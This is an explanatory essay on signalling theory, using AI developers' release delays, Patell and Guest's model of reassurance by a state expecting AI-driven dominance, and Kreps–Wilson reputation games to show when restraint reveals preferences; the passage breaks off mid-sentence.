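# Signalling hidden preferences through early restraint

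## What can holding back reveal about an actor's preferences?

Signalling theory is the branch of game theory that studies how people, firms and states learn one another's private information by watching what they do. In its best-known early example, *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer who cannot see an applicant's productivity might infer it from schooling. The same reasoning extends from ability to preferences. An actor who gives up an advantage early in a long interaction, by cooperating, slowing down or paying for safety, may show others how much it dislikes harm, risk, inequality or conflict. This depends on what an actor without that dislike would have done in the same position.

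Suppose two AI developers each have a powerful system close to release, and neither is sure its own system is safe. Each can release now or hold back for six months of testing. Both have a fair idea of how many customers and how much standing a delay would lose, but neither knows how much the other fears an accident. The second developer sees the first one's decision before making its own. If the first delays, the second would like to know whether its rival takes accidents seriously, because if so, the second may be able to wait too.

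Game theorists call what an actor privately knows about itself its type. Here an actor's type is its preferences, and two types are enough. The averse type strongly dislikes causing an accident, while the unconcerned type hardly minds. The second developer starts with a prior, the probability it gives to the first developer being averse before seeing what that developer does. After seeing a delay or a release, it holds a posterior, which is the updated probability.

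### How far a delay should move an observer

Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that one developer in three is averse to causing an accident. Averse developers delay release with probability 0.9, and unconcerned ones with probability 0.3, perhaps because of a bug or a slow sales department. In a group of thirty, nine of the ten averse developers and six of the twenty unconcerned ones delay. Nine of the fifteen that delay are averse, so a delay raises the probability that a developer is averse from 1/3 to 0.6. A release lowers it to 1/15, since only one of the fifteen that release is averse.

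There is a quicker way to the same answer. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the act from one type divided by its probability from the other, here 0.9/0.3 = 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 2 by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 2, which is again a probability of 0.6. A more sceptical observer who started at 0.1 would multiply odds of 1 to 9 by the same ratio and end at 0.25. Two regulators can therefore agree on how strongly a delay counts as evidence and still disagree about the developer's preferences, because they started with different priors.

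The cost of the delay does not enter this calculation directly and matters only through its effect on who is willing to act. If a delay cost a billion dollars and both types chose it nine times in ten, the ratio would be 1 and the observer would learn nothing. A free gesture that averse developers made three times as often as unconcerned ones would move the estimate to 0.6, just as the delay did.

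That effect is the difficult part, though. A medical test's error rates stay the same when patients learn about them, but a developer that learns that delays earn trust has a new reason to delay. Once unconcerned developers notice this, the 0.3 starts to rise. The two probabilities the observer needs result from everyone's calculations, so finding them requires a notion of equilibrium.

### When the two types act differently

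*Lecture 3* (Wolitzky, 2024) defines perfect Bayesian equilibrium for signalling games. In such an equilibrium, each type acts in its own best interest given how observers will respond, and observers respond in their own best interest given their beliefs. Observers use Bayes' theorem to update their beliefs after any act that some type takes in the equilibrium. If they see an act that no type takes, they may hold any belief, as long as their response is best for them given that belief.

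Suppose holding back loses either developer 16 units of commercial advantage. The averse type gets 10 of these back because it runs a smaller risk of an accident it would hate, and the unconcerned type gets back only 2, so their net costs are 6 and 14. Suppose also that being taken for averse is worth 10 to either type, since a reassured rival will also wait, and that being half-believed is worth half as much. The averse type then gains 10 − 6 = 4 by holding back, while the unconcerned type would lose 4. Only the averse type delays, so a delay reveals which type the developer is. This is a separating equilibrium, in which different types act differently. Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, states the general requirement that the gain from being believed (here 10) must lie between the two groups' costs of sending the signal (here 6 and 14).

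If delaying reduced the unconcerned type's payoff by only 7, full separation would fail, because imitating the averse type would bring a reward of 10. But if every unconcerned developer imitated, a delay would leave the observer's belief at the prior of 1/3, the reward would fall to 3.3, and imitation would no longer be worthwhile. The equilibrium is instead semi-separating, meaning that a type randomises and its act only partly reveals it. The averse type always delays and the unconcerned type delays 3 times in 14. After a delay, the observer puts the probability of the averse type at 0.7, which makes the reward exactly 7 and the unconcerned type indifferent. The reputation game of Kreps and Wilson has the same structure. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) includes a version in which a "sane" player randomises between accommodating a rival and three ways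 of preying on it, each of which one committed type always uses. Accommodation identifies the sane player for certain, but after any predatory act the observer considers the sane player and the matching committed type equally likely.

If the costs drop to 2 and 3, both types can hold back every time, since even the diluted reward of 3.3 exceeds either cost. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which the types act alike and the observer's estimate stays at 1/3. Spence found the same possibility in the job market, where everyone may acquire a qualification that doesn't help employers tell people apart, because employers would assume the worst of anyone without it. An industry in which every firm follows a customary testing period could be in this position. The custom may make the products safer, but an observer learns nothing about a firm from seeing it comply.

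Even with costs of 6 and 14, the two types may not separate. Both might release immediately, with observers reading nothing into a delay. Each developer would then get the 3.3 that follows from the observers' prior, and the averse one would have no reason to delay. The Intuitive Criterion, which Cho and Kreps proposed in 1987, tests such outcomes by excluding beliefs that attribute an unexpected act to a type that could never gain from it. An unconcerned developer could not gain from delaying even if everyone then believed it was averse, so observers should attribute a delay to the averse type. The averse type then gets 4 by delaying, slightly more than 3.3, so the outcome in which both release immediately fails the test. With a prior of one half, releasing immediately would be worth 5, and the averse developer would do better not to delay.

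### Spence's condition

In Spence's 1973 example, one group of workers has productivity 1 and pays *y* for *y* units of education, while another has productivity 2 and pays only *y*/2. Suppose an employer expects workers with at least *y*\* units to have productivity 2 and the rest to have productivity 1, and sets wages to match. These expectations will be confirmed whenever 1 < *y*\* < 2. If *y*\* is below that range, the less productive group also gets the education, and if it is above, neither group does. Education in the example doesn't raise anyone's output, but it works as a signal because it costs the more productive workers less. The critical assumption of Spence's theory is that signalling costs are negatively correlated with the hidden quality.

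He also pointed out that the correlation is necessary but not sufficient for signalling to work. If education came only in amounts of one unit or three, one unit would not distinguish the better group, and three would not be worth it to that group. A developer that could delay only one week or three years could have the same problem, no matter how sincerely it feared an accident.

Later theorists turned the assumption into the single-crossing condition, which requires that more restraint is always relatively cheaper for the more averse type. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives the formal version. Write U(*t*, *s*, *a*) for the payoff to type *t* when it sends signal *s* and meets with response *a*. Then, for any larger signal *s*′ > *s* and any higher type *t*′ > *t*:

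if U(*t*, *s*, *a*) ≤ U(*t*, *s*′, *a*′), then U(*t*′, *s*, *a*) < U(*t*′, *s*′, *a*′)

In the developers' case, if a moderately averse firm finds a long delay and the trust it earns at least as good as a short delay and less trust, then a more averse firm must strictly prefer the long delay. The condition is called single crossing because, on a graph of the length of the delay against the favourableness of the response, the curves joining the combinations that each type likes equally well cross only once for any two types. When the condition holds, more averse types hold back at least as much as less averse types in equilibrium. They may hold back equally, so pooling remains possible.

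Frankel and Kartik (2026) show in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* that making an act more burdensome need not make it more convincing. Their model has a continuum of types and a signal that can take any size, and the burden of an act is its difficulty multiplied by the strain it puts on the type. If every act becomes harder, actors choose smaller acts, so they bear the same burden and reveal as much as before. In the simplest family of such models, signalling uses up a share β/(β + σ) of what each type would gain if it could prove itself without any burden. Here β measures how steeply the reward rises with the perceived type, and σ measures how quickly higher types' advantage in bearing the burden grows. In the usual textbook case both equal 1, so half the gain is lost. Types can separate with less waste when the same act is much more burdensome for some types than for others, and making acts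 harder for everyone does not create that difference.

The averse type need not lose anything by holding back. Rasmusen (2005), in *Signalling*, notes that separation can occur even if the signal leaves the better type no worse off, or better off, so long as it leaves the other type worse off. A developer that feared an accident enough would delay even if nobody were watching. Its delay would still be informative, even though the developer didn't intend it as a message.

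### Averse to what?

So far, aversion has meant dislike of an accident that one's own system causes. An actor with this aversion loses less, on balance, by holding back. A dislike of being exploited or overtaken has the opposite effect, and an actor can easily have both dislikes.

The developer whose delay has a net cost of 6 might also hate to fall behind. Suppose the humiliation of seeing the rival release in the meantime would cost it another 12, on top of the lost business, and it puts the chance of that at one half. Its expected cost of delay then rises by 6, to 12. Being believed is still worth only 10, so it releases. An observer who considers only the two original types will conclude that it is unconcerned about accidents, even though it fears causing one exactly as much as the developer that waited.

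The word "averse" therefore means little unless we say which outcome the actor dislikes. Inequality aversion can be a dislike of being ahead, which favours restraint, or of being behind, which works against it. A state that dislikes conflict may disarm to avoid doing harm or arm to avoid suffering it. Harm aversion favours restraint only so far as the actor's restraint reduces the harm. Even a developer that dislikes accidents no matter who causes them may hurry to release its system, to keep customers from adopting a rival's system that it believes is less safe.

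An observer cannot separate actors along two dimensions from a single choice between delay and release. Rasmusen makes the corresponding point about companies that issue shares, which need two signals to reveal two characteristics that others cannot see. A developer might, for instance, delay and also offer to let the rival release first. The delay alone could reflect a strong fear of accidents or a mild dislike of being second, while the offer is mainly evidence of how much the developer dislikes being second.

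### Why the first move is special

Being believed is worth 10 because others will later decide whether to wait, share information or sign an agreement, and they will base those decisions on what they saw the developer do. In a last decision, there are no later partners to influence, so the reward is zero and even the developer with a net loss of 6 from holding back will release. Only a developer that would prefer to delay anyway then holds back.

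The reward for being believed is largest early on. If two later partners watch the first move instead of one, being believed is worth 20. Both costs, 6 and 14, are then below the reward, so the unconcerned type starts to imitate the concerned type and the two no longer separate. A delay that used to settle the question now leaves the observer's belief at 0.7. Similarly, in Rasmusen's version of the job market model, widening the gap between the two ability levels destroys the separating equilibrium, because there is only one level of education to acquire and the reward now exceeds its cost for everybody. Every type therefore has the most reason to manage its first move, because that is the move later partners most want to interpret. How long an unconcerned actor keeps imitating in a repeated game depends on further conditions. The argument also assumes that others can see the costly act,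 which is often untrue of a safety investment.

Spence deliberately left this motive out. His job applicants enter the market too seldom to build a reputation, so the cost of education serves the purpose that reputation would serve for a more permanent participant, such as a developer, government or central bank. Vickers (1986), in *Signalling in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, applied the idea to policymakers whose relative dislike of inflation and unemployment the public cannot observe. Because expectations depend on those preferences, a policymaker has an incentive to shape beliefs about them through current decisions. Wolitzky concludes that a central bank is tougher on inflation today than it would otherwise be, to show that it will be tough tomorrow.

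There is evidence that people use early restraint as a signal. In *First Impressions Matter*, Hansen and McMahon tested two predictions on the votes of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee: all members should become less tough on inflation over time, and those who give more weight to output should soften more. The votes strongly supported both. They estimate that signalling raises the probability that a new member votes for high interest rates by up to 35%. The second prediction is the better test of signalling, because members might all soften for other reasons as they learn the job. If those who care more about output also soften more, the gap between members with different preferences widens with experience, and a member's later votes are a better guide to their preferences than the early ones.

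## Which costs make restraint believable?

The developer's delay was informative because waiting cost less for a developer that feared an accident than for one that didn't. Whether others believe an actor's restraint is sincere therefore depends on the kind of cost it bears as well as the amount. International relations scholars have studied this closely because governments often need to convince rivals of intentions the rivals cannot see.

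*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a threat or a promise credible. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public commitment that will lose them support at home if they break it. Or they can sink costs by spending money in advance, as a government does when it mobilises troops. A leader who ties her hands loses nothing if she keeps her word, but money she has sunk is gone whatever she does next.

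Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these are two of four possibilities, since a sender can incur a cost now or later, and the cost may or may not depend on whether it follows through. Installment costs are future costs that the sender will incur whatever happens. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country to show that it would defend that country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Reducible costs are costs that the sender incurs now and can recover, at least in part, by following through. A government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis spends the money at once, but the shelters reduce its losses only if it goes to war as it threatened.

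Most real signals combine several of these costs. Mobilising troops is expensive, but it also improves the chance of winning and makes backing down more embarrassing. Even the nuclear base involves both an initial outlay and upkeep, and the upkeep may be larger. Quek estimated the cost of maintaining the weapons at one European base at about $260 million a year, while the specialised storage at existing airbases cost $384 million in total.

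In December 2017 Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, each in one of four experiments. Participants read that country X had threatened to go to war unless country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

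| Type of cost | When X pays | Effect of keeping its word | Rating at cost 0 | at cost 2 | at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | X pays nothing | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk | Now | None | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | Later | None | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now | X gets the money back | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs made the threat more credible, but low ones did not. Even high installment costs made no statistically significant difference compared with no cost. Only reducible costs raised the credibility rating at each step. This contrast is less secure than it looks, because the threat with no cost was the same in all four experiments, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording of the descriptions must have affected the answers. At the high level, reducible costs and tied-hands costs made the threat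 almost equally credible. The participants were also judging threats, and a cost that makes a threat believable may not make a promise of restraint believable.

### A state that expects to become dominant

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply Quek's four mechanisms to a promise of restraint. They consider a future in which powerful AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every field of power and keep that position indefinitely. They don't claim that such an advantage is possible, only that other governments might fear it and start a preventive war before it arrives. The United States would then want to show that it would not use the advantage to threaten their survival.

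Their model has two states. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. The game runs as follows:

1. A chooses how costly a signal to send.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side *c*.
3. If B doesn't attack, A obtains its decisive advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

Exploiting the advantage is worth *V* to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. If A exploits it, B loses *L*, which is greater than *c*. If A leaves the advantage unused, both sides get zero, apart from the cost of any signal A has sent. B therefore prefers war now if A is sure to exploit its advantage, and peace if A will hold back.

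Now let the signal be a sunk cost of *m*. For it to separate the two types, the restrained state must pay *m* and be left in peace, while the aggressive state pays nothing and suffers an attack. Neither may want to switch. The restrained state gets −*m* by paying and −*c* by not paying. The aggressive state gets −*c* by not paying, but if it pays and B trusts it, it gets *V* − *m*. This gives two conditions:

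restrained state willing to pay: *m* ≤ *c*

aggressive state unwilling to imitate: *m* ≥ *V* + *c*

No signal can satisfy both conditions if *V* is greater than zero. Suppose that war costs 10 and dominance is worth 40. The restrained state will accept a cost of up to 10 to avoid a war. The aggressive state will accept up to 50, because peace saves it the same 10 and also gives it the chance to gain 40. A signal that cost 30 would therefore be worth sending only for the aggressive state.

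The result holds even if the advantage is small. If dominance were worth only 1, the aggressive state would still give up as much as 11 to be believed. In the developers' case, both types gained the same from being believed, and the type that deserved belief lost less by delaying. Here both types lose the same amount by signalling, but the type that doesn't deserve belief gains more from it. Partial separation fails for the same reason, since an aggressive state would give up at least as much as a restrained one to make an attack less likely.

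Installment costs do not help either. A would have to pay them whether or not it exploited its advantage, so the two conditions stay the same. Patell and Guest add that a sum that looks large today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer.

If both types make the sacrifice, B learns nothing and must rely on its prior. B's expected loss is *L* multiplied by the probability that A is aggressive if it waits, and *c* if it goes to war. With *L* = 100 and *c* = 10, B attacks if it thinks A is more than 10% likely to be aggressive, however much A has sacrificed.

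### Promises with a penalty

Tying hands changes what A will want to do after it becomes dominant. Suppose A promises not to exploit its advantage and will incur a penalty of *m* if it breaks the promise. The restrained type has no reason to break it. The aggressive type would get *V* − *m* by breaking it and zero by keeping it, so it keeps the promise if *m* is at least *V*, which is 40 in the example. B can then leave either type in peace. Both types make the promise, because B would attack a state that refused, and neither incurs the penalty.

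This is a pooling equilibrium, so B is safe but learns nothing about A's preferences. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon's distinction with clarifying the difference between commitment and signalling, which scholars had often confused. A penalty of 40 is a commitment. Someone who watched A hold back for years under it could not tell whether A had no wish to dominate or was merely deterred by the penalty.

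Raising the penalty further does not separate the types either. At 1,000, an aggressive A would still make the promise, keep it and get zero, which is better than a war that costs it 10. Patell and Guest find that the types separate only if an aggressive state would rather fight now than have a decisive advantage and leave it unused. It might prefer war if it was convinced that B would use the time to build powerful AI of its own. If only the aggressive type bears a cost, *r*, for leaving the advantage unused, the types separate when *r* is at least *c* and the penalty is at least *V* + *c*.

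With *r* = 15 and a penalty of 50, an aggressive state that made the promise would lose 10 by breaking it and 15 by keeping it. It would also lose 10 in a war, so it can refuse to promise and accept the attack. The restrained state promises and loses nothing. But the same fear makes smaller penalties less useful. A penalty of 45 would have restrained an aggressive state that could tolerate an unused advantage, but a state with *r* = 15 would break the promise, since it would lose only 5 by doing so. An aggressive state that refused to promise would also be unusual, because it would be choosing to be attacked before its advantage arrives when it could promise and wait.

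Reducible costs work in much the same way. A hands over a deposit and gets it back if it does not exploit its advantage, so a deposit of at least *V* restrains both types. The deposit separates them only if the aggressive type again prefers war to an unused advantage. The practical difference is that A has already paid, so nobody has to find a way to punish a dominant state afterwards.

### Could the penalty be large enough?

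Patell and Guest doubt that the usual penalty for breaking a promise, a loss of support or reputation, would deter a state from exploiting a decisive advantage. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. Countries normally punish one another by withholding later cooperation, but a state that had become dominant might no longer need it.

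The experimental evidence on voters is mixed. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Makito Takei, who concluded that the prospect of punishment at home can make assurances credible. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) cites experiments in which the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all, and notes that attempts to replicate two studies with more favourable results failed. The favourable results also concern ordinary disputes, in which a leader has much less to gain by breaking a promise.

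Institutions could raise the penalty somewhat. If the law required a president to consult Congress before using force, overriding its objections would do the president more political damage. The law's wording would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill, which Congress did not pass, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that a first strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and end within a week.

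A deposit could in principle be as large as necessary. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States might place assets in escrow with an independent third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its commitment. If the third party returned them on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait for that date and then attack. To avoid this, the United States could permanently keep a large number of its AI chips in another country, where American users could reach them remotely and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. An aggressive United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its victim. Governments seem unlikely to agree to a deposit of that size, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely today.

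They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which remove the option altogether. For example, a country might build weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Its rivals would then have to verify that the limits worked, that nobody could trick the sensors, and that the country had no second arsenal without such limits.

### When preferences may change

So far A's type has been fixed. A government's preferences may change, however, because new leaders take office or because the same leaders want more once they can have it. Patell and Guest therefore let a restrained A become aggressive, with probability *p*, between its signal and the moment when it gains its advantage. Even if the signal has convinced B that A is restrained today, waiting now has an expected cost of *pL*. B will refrain from attacking only if this is no more than the cost of war:

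*p* ≤ *c*/*L*

With *c* = 10 and *L* = 100, the limit is 10%, so a one-in-eight chance that A will turn aggressive would be enough to make B attack a state that it knows to be restrained. If B also doubts A's present preferences, it can tolerate less risk that A will change. For example, if B is 95% sure that A is restrained today, it can tolerate only about a 5% chance of change.

Patell and Guest present this as a problem for the equilibrium in which both types keep a promise. But a penalty of at least *V* would stop a government that became aggressive later just as it would stop one that was aggressive from the start. The condition therefore applies where B relies on its estimate of A's preferences, or where the new leaders value dominance more than anyone expected when the two sides set the penalty. The second case is quite possible, since nobody has seen how leaders behave with so much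 power. Earlier restraint is then weak evidence, because it shows what a government wanted before it had the opportunity to dominate.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The proof about sunk costs assumes that war is equally bad for both types. Restrained and aggressive states differ only in what they would gain from dominance, so the restrained state is averse to dominating others but no more averse to war than the aggressive state. Suppose instead that the restrained state would lose 60 from war and the aggressive state only 10. The restrained state would then spend up to 60 to be left in peace, while the aggressive state would still spend no more than 50, so a sunk cost of 55 would separate them. A sunk cost can therefore identify a restrained state if its aversion to war outweighs everything the aggressive state hopes to gain.

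The proof also assumes that a given signal costs both types the same. Scrapping weapons that are useful mainly for conquest would presumably cost an aggressive state more. With war at 10 and dominance at 40, the aggressive state will accept a cost of up to 50 and the restrained state only up to 10, so the act would have to cost the aggressive state at least five times as much. Differences that large may be rare. As Yoder notes, a peaceful state that reduces its forces also exposes itself to attack from third parties, so disarmament can be costly for it too.

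Patell and Guest respond to their own pessimistic result by questioning the model's assumption that B knows A will obtain a decisive advantage. Real adversaries may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would last long enough to matter. Suppose B thinks there is a one in four chance that A will become dominant. With the same costs as before, B attacks only if it thinks A is more than 40% likely to be aggressive, compared with 10% when B was certain of A's dominance. If B starts at 60%, A has to reduce that estimate by a third, to 40%, which doesn't require complete proof of good intentions.

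This lowers the standard for a signal, but it does not make sunk costs informative. An aggressive state with a one in four chance of gaining 40 would give up as much as 20 to avoid an attack, which is still twice what a restrained one would give up. Uncertainty is more useful when combined with penalties, especially if aggressive states differ in how much they want dominance. Suppose the value they place on it is spread evenly between 0 and 80, and B again thinks A is 60% likely to be aggressive. Keeping the peace then requires a penalty of about 67 if B is certain that A will become dominant, but only 27 if B puts the chance at one in four. The smaller penalty would hold back only a third of the aggressive states, but that brings the probability of a breach under 40%.

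So the reply is a good one when the aim is to prevent war. It is less useful for learning A's preferences, since all types would still make the promise. Patell and Guest also concede that if adversaries were confident that the United States would become dominant and that it wanted to exploit this, reassurance might require technical breakthroughs as well as a lot of policy work.

### When the sender wants to look tough

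Sunk costs work much better for a state that wants to deter an attack by looking willing to fight. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) study a defender that holds something a challenger might try to seize. The defender is either resolved, meaning it would fight to keep it, or unresolved, meaning it would give it up.

In one of their numerical examples, the prize is worth 3 to the resolved defender and 0.8 to the unresolved one. War would leave the resolved defender with an expected 0.3, so it loses 2.7 if attacked. The unresolved defender surrenders the prize if attacked and loses only 0.8. Convincing the challenger of its resolve reduces a defender's probability of being attacked by 0.4, so being believed is worth 1.08 to the resolved defender and 0.32 to the unresolved one. An expense between those two figures separates them, because only the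 resolved defender would accept it. In the example of the dominant state, being believed was worth 10 to the state that deserved to be believed and 50 to the one that did not.

Tying hands has a drawback in deterrence that it lacks in Patell and Guest's model. A large penalty for backing down can lock an unresolved defender into a war it would otherwise have avoided. A small penalty lets it bluff, and a challenger that tests the threat sometimes ends up at war with a resolved defender. Sawada and colleagues find that when only small penalties are feasible, a state does better with a different kind of commitment. Before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it binds itself to a rule that sets which costly act it will take at each level of resolve. It remains free to fight or back down.

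Once the rule is binding, the act only has to be visible, not expensive enough to discourage imitation, so the state uses the cheapest one available. If the state is more likely than not to be resolved, it saves money by committing to spend only if it is unresolved. Spending is then a sign of weakness, and an observer who did not know the rule would draw the wrong conclusion from it. Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could provide the commitment, and they see a partial precedent in the American DEFCON system, which links levels of threat to planned military measures. A similar rule for restraint would have to bind even an aggressive government with a strong incentive to cheat.

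Yoder argues more generally that reassuring others is harder than showing resolve. A rising state that hopes to exploit others later has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, so that nobody stops its rise. A rising state that lacks resolve has less reason to bluff, because it can concede now and bargain from a stronger position later. American observers had trouble judging China's intentions in the early 2000s because they would have expected both a friendly China and a hostile one biding its time to cooperate with US-led institutions, as China did.

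It may also be unclear which issue motivates a state's behaviour. China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect national identity, which matters little to the United States, or a wish to control shipping routes, which matters a great deal. A state with hostile aims will want others to believe the harmless explanation. In coercive bargaining, by contrast, it would want its opponent to know which issue it cared about most, since that is where it wants concessions.

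Yoder does not rule out reassurance, but he is less optimistic than Andrew Kydd, whose theory holds that acts that distinguish friendly states from hostile ones are always available. The observing state may be able to solve part of the problem. A declining power can maintain a limited policy of containment whatever the rising state does, which reduces the reward for pretending to be friendly. It can also withdraw from a region and watch what the rising state does there. This is risky, but restraint is better evidence of a state's preferences when nobody is forcing it to hold back.

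## When do unconcerned actors imitate early restraint?

A rising state that cooperates while it is weak and exploits others once it is strong imitates a friendly state in its early years. In the early 1980s, game theorists worked out how long such imitation can last. They first had to explain why it would begin at all, because the simplest reasoning implies that it never should.

Suppose a developer deals with ten partners in turn. Each partner knows how the developer treated the earlier ones and decides whether to share confidential research. If the partner shares, the developer can keep to the agreed use or break the agreement by using the research to rush out a product. The payoffs are again invented. A partner gains 1 if the developer keeps the agreement, loses 1 if the developer breaks it, and gets zero if it doesn't share. The developer gets 6 from each agreement it keeps, 10 from each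 one it breaks, and zero from a partner that doesn't share.

If everyone knows that the developer cares only about these payoffs, nobody shares. The developer has no later partners to impress when it deals with the last one, so it would exploit that partner, and the last partner refuses. The developer has nothing to gain from treating the ninth partner well, so the ninth refuses too, and so on back to the first. Reinhard Selten found the same logic in a game about a chain store that might fight off new competitors. He called it the chain-store paradox because real firms seem to build reputations.

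Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by supposing that competitors think the store might be a type that enjoys fighting. A competitor gains *b* by entering unopposed and loses 1 − *b* if the store fights. With *n* competitors still to come, including itself, it stays out if it thinks the probability of the fighting type is above *bⁿ*. If *b* is one half, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to keep competitors out while more than ten remain, because an ordinary store would also fight to protect its reputation. Kreps and Wilson were studying toughness, but the argument applies equally well to restraint.

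### Backwards from the last partner

Suppose the developer's partners initially think there is a 10% chance that it is averse to harming them and will keep every agreement. The unconcerned type has the payoffs given above.

The unconcerned developer will certainly exploit the last partner. That partner therefore shares only if it thinks the developer is at least 50% likely to be averse.

With two partners left, an unconcerned developer that keeps the agreement gives up 4 now in the hope of getting 10 from the last partner. If unconcerned developers always did this, the last partner would learn nothing from a kept agreement, and would still refuse if it had started with an estimate below 50% that the developer was averse. If they never did it, a kept agreement would prove that the developer was averse, and the last partner would share. Imitation would then bring 16 in total, compared with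 10 for immediate exploitation. In equilibrium, the unconcerned developer therefore randomises, keeping the agreement with the probability that raises the last partner's estimate to exactly 50%. The last partner is then indifferent and shares with probability 0.4, so the developer's expected reward from it is 4, the same amount it gave up. The second-to-last partner anticipates this and shares if its own estimate is at least 25%.

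By the same argument, the threshold is 1/8 with three partners left and 1/16 with four. These match Kreps and Wilson's thresholds when *b* is one half. With five or more left, the initial 10% exceeds what the next partner requires, so the unconcerned developer is certain to keep the agreement.

| Partners left | Estimate needed for sharing | Partner's estimate | Chance that an unconcerned developer keeps the agreement | Estimate after a kept agreement |
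|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 5 | 1/1,024 to 1/32 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 10% | 78% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 12.5% | 43% | 25% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Imitation stops because fewer and fewer later partners remain to reward it. Adding ninety partners would add ninety rounds at the start in which imitation is certain and leave the last four rows unchanged. Halving the initial estimate to 5% would lengthen the uncertain phase by only one partner.

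The unconcerned developer must also care enough about the future to imitate restraint. If it gave the next encounter less than 40% of the weight of the present one, the later gain of 10 would not make up for giving up 4 now, and it would exploit the first partner that shared. Restraint would then distinguish the types from the first encounter, although partners would share only if their initial estimate was at least 50%. Kreps and Wilson find that a store that heavily discounts the future likewise gives in to the first competitor that enters.

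### Imitating someone who reciprocates

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) applies the idea to two players who both have to decide whether to hold back. In each round of a prisoner's dilemma, the players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *a*, which is more than 1, and the cooperator gets *b*, which is less than 0. The second player thinks there is a small probability, δ, that the first is committed to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move.

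If the first player is not committed and defects against a partner who has just cooperated, both know from then on that it is not playing tit-for-tat, and both defect until the end. Its total gain from that point is therefore at most *a*. The value of imitating tit-for-tat grows with the number of rounds left, because the second player can always get something close to δ per round by cooperating, and an imitator's payoff stays close to its partner's. Imitation is certain while more than

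(2*a* − 4*b* + 2δ)/δ

rounds remain. With *a* = 1.5, *b* = −1 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 72, so in a game of a thousand rounds the uncommitted player imitates for at least the first 928. It may well continue for longer, since Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, later tested the model in the laboratory and concluded that it appeared to predict behaviour well.

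Imitation can work even when it deceives no one. Suppose the second player knows that the first is not committed to tit-for-tat, but the first isn't sure that the second knows. The first will still imitate tit-for-tat in the hope of being believed, and the second will play along because the second benefits from pretending to believe it. Kreps and colleagues show that this can continue through further layers of doubt about who knows what. Long cooperation between two rivals is therefore poor evidence that either trusts the other.

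A second version of their model replaces the tit-for-tat player with one who enjoys cooperating with a cooperator. In this version, a small doubt about only one player's preferences does not produce cooperation. If everyone knows that the other player would always rather defect, both defect throughout, because nothing the first player does can win that partner's cooperation. Imitating a type therefore helps only if the audience would respond well to that type.

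### One cooperative round, then a betrayal

Duffy and Muñoz-García (2013), in *Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences*, supply such an audience. Their players may dislike inequality in the way that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. A player who receives *x* while the other receives *y* has utility

*x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

α measures envy, the dislike of being behind, and β measures guilt, the dislike of being ahead. The players play a prisoner's dilemma exactly twice. Both know that the second player feels enough guilt to cooperate with a cooperator, but only the first player knows whether it feels enough guilt to do the same.

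Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 4, mutual defection pays each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Guilt of strength β reduces the value of that 5 to 5 − 5β, so a player is willing to cooperate with a cooperator if β is at least 0.2. The concerned type has guilt and envy of 0.3 each, which makes exploiting a cooperator worth 3.5 to it and being exploited worth −1.5. The second player has the same preferences as the concerned type, while the unconcerned type feels neither guilt nor envy.

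When the players move simultaneously, there is an equilibrium in which both types of the first player cooperate in the first round and only the concerned type cooperates in the second. The unconcerned type gets 4 + 5 = 9 by waiting to defect. If it defected at once, it would get 5 and then 1, because its partner would no longer cooperate. Writing *R* for the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *E* for the value of exploiting a cooperator, the condition for imitating is

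*R* + *E* ≥ *E* + *P*

This always holds because *R* is larger than *P*. The unconcerned player can exploit its partner only once, so it does better if both players cooperate in the other round than if both defect.

The second player must be willing to cooperate in the final round even though the first round has told it nothing. If *q* is the probability that the first player is concerned, this requires

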